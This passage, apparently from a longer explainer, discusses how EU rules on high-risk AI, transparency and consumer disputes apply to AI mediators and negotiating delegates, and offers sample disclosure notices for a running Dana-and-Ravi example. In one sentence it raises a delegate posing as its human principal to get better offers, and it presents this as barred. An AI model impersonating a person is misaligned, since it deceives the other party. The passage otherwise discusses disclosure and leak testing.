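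The draft treats AI that parties and their lawyers use in court cases as outside the high-risk category, because parties and lawyers don't act for the court. The same reasoning suggests that a delegate is outside it too. But a supplier can't avoid the category by splitting a system into parts, because the Commission would assess connected components together. For example, two private instances and a drafter would count as one system if their combined purpose was high-risk. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change the classification.

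The high-risk duties for this category will apply from 2 December 2027, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

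The Act's transparency rules took effect sooner and have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. They require providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, unless that is obvious. This covers a shared mediator, and it should also cover a delegate that writes to the other party. So in the EU, Dana's delegate could not pose as Dana to avoid the lower offers that people make to an AI.

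Ravi is a trader and Dana is a consumer, so if they lived in the EU, its separate rules on consumer disputes could matter. The 2025 amendments entitle the parties to know when a dispute resolution body uses automated means in deciding a case, and to ask for a human to review the outcome. The European Commission's draft describes these rights as additional to the AI Act. They also cover software too simple to count as AI, such as a midpoint calculator.

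### What to tell people before they start

Guidance in the Virginia courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* tells mediators to disclose the technology they use, get informed consent from all parties and let anyone who is uncomfortable opt out. Consent means little if the explanation is on page nine of the terms of service. A notice for a shared mediator could fit on one screen:

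> This is an AI mediator. It works for both of you, so it is not your adviser. Ravi can read everything you type here. It can suggest terms, but only you can accept them for yourself. You can stop at any time, and you can get independent advice before you sign.

For a caucus, the notice would instead say who can read the private session, which facts may influence a proposal and what the other party might infer from it. A delegate needs a different one:

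> This AI works only for you. It can accept a price of up to £6,800 without asking you again. It will tell Ravi that it is an AI. He may be using a stronger model. The company that runs this AI also supplies Ravi's.

The application can then ask Dana whom the AI works for and who can see what she types, and explain again if she gets either wrong. It should also give her the test results as figures, such as "We found no leaks in 300 tests, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 100." This is more useful to her than a promise that her secrets are safe, and she may decide to keep facts like the one about Hollis Tiles to herself.
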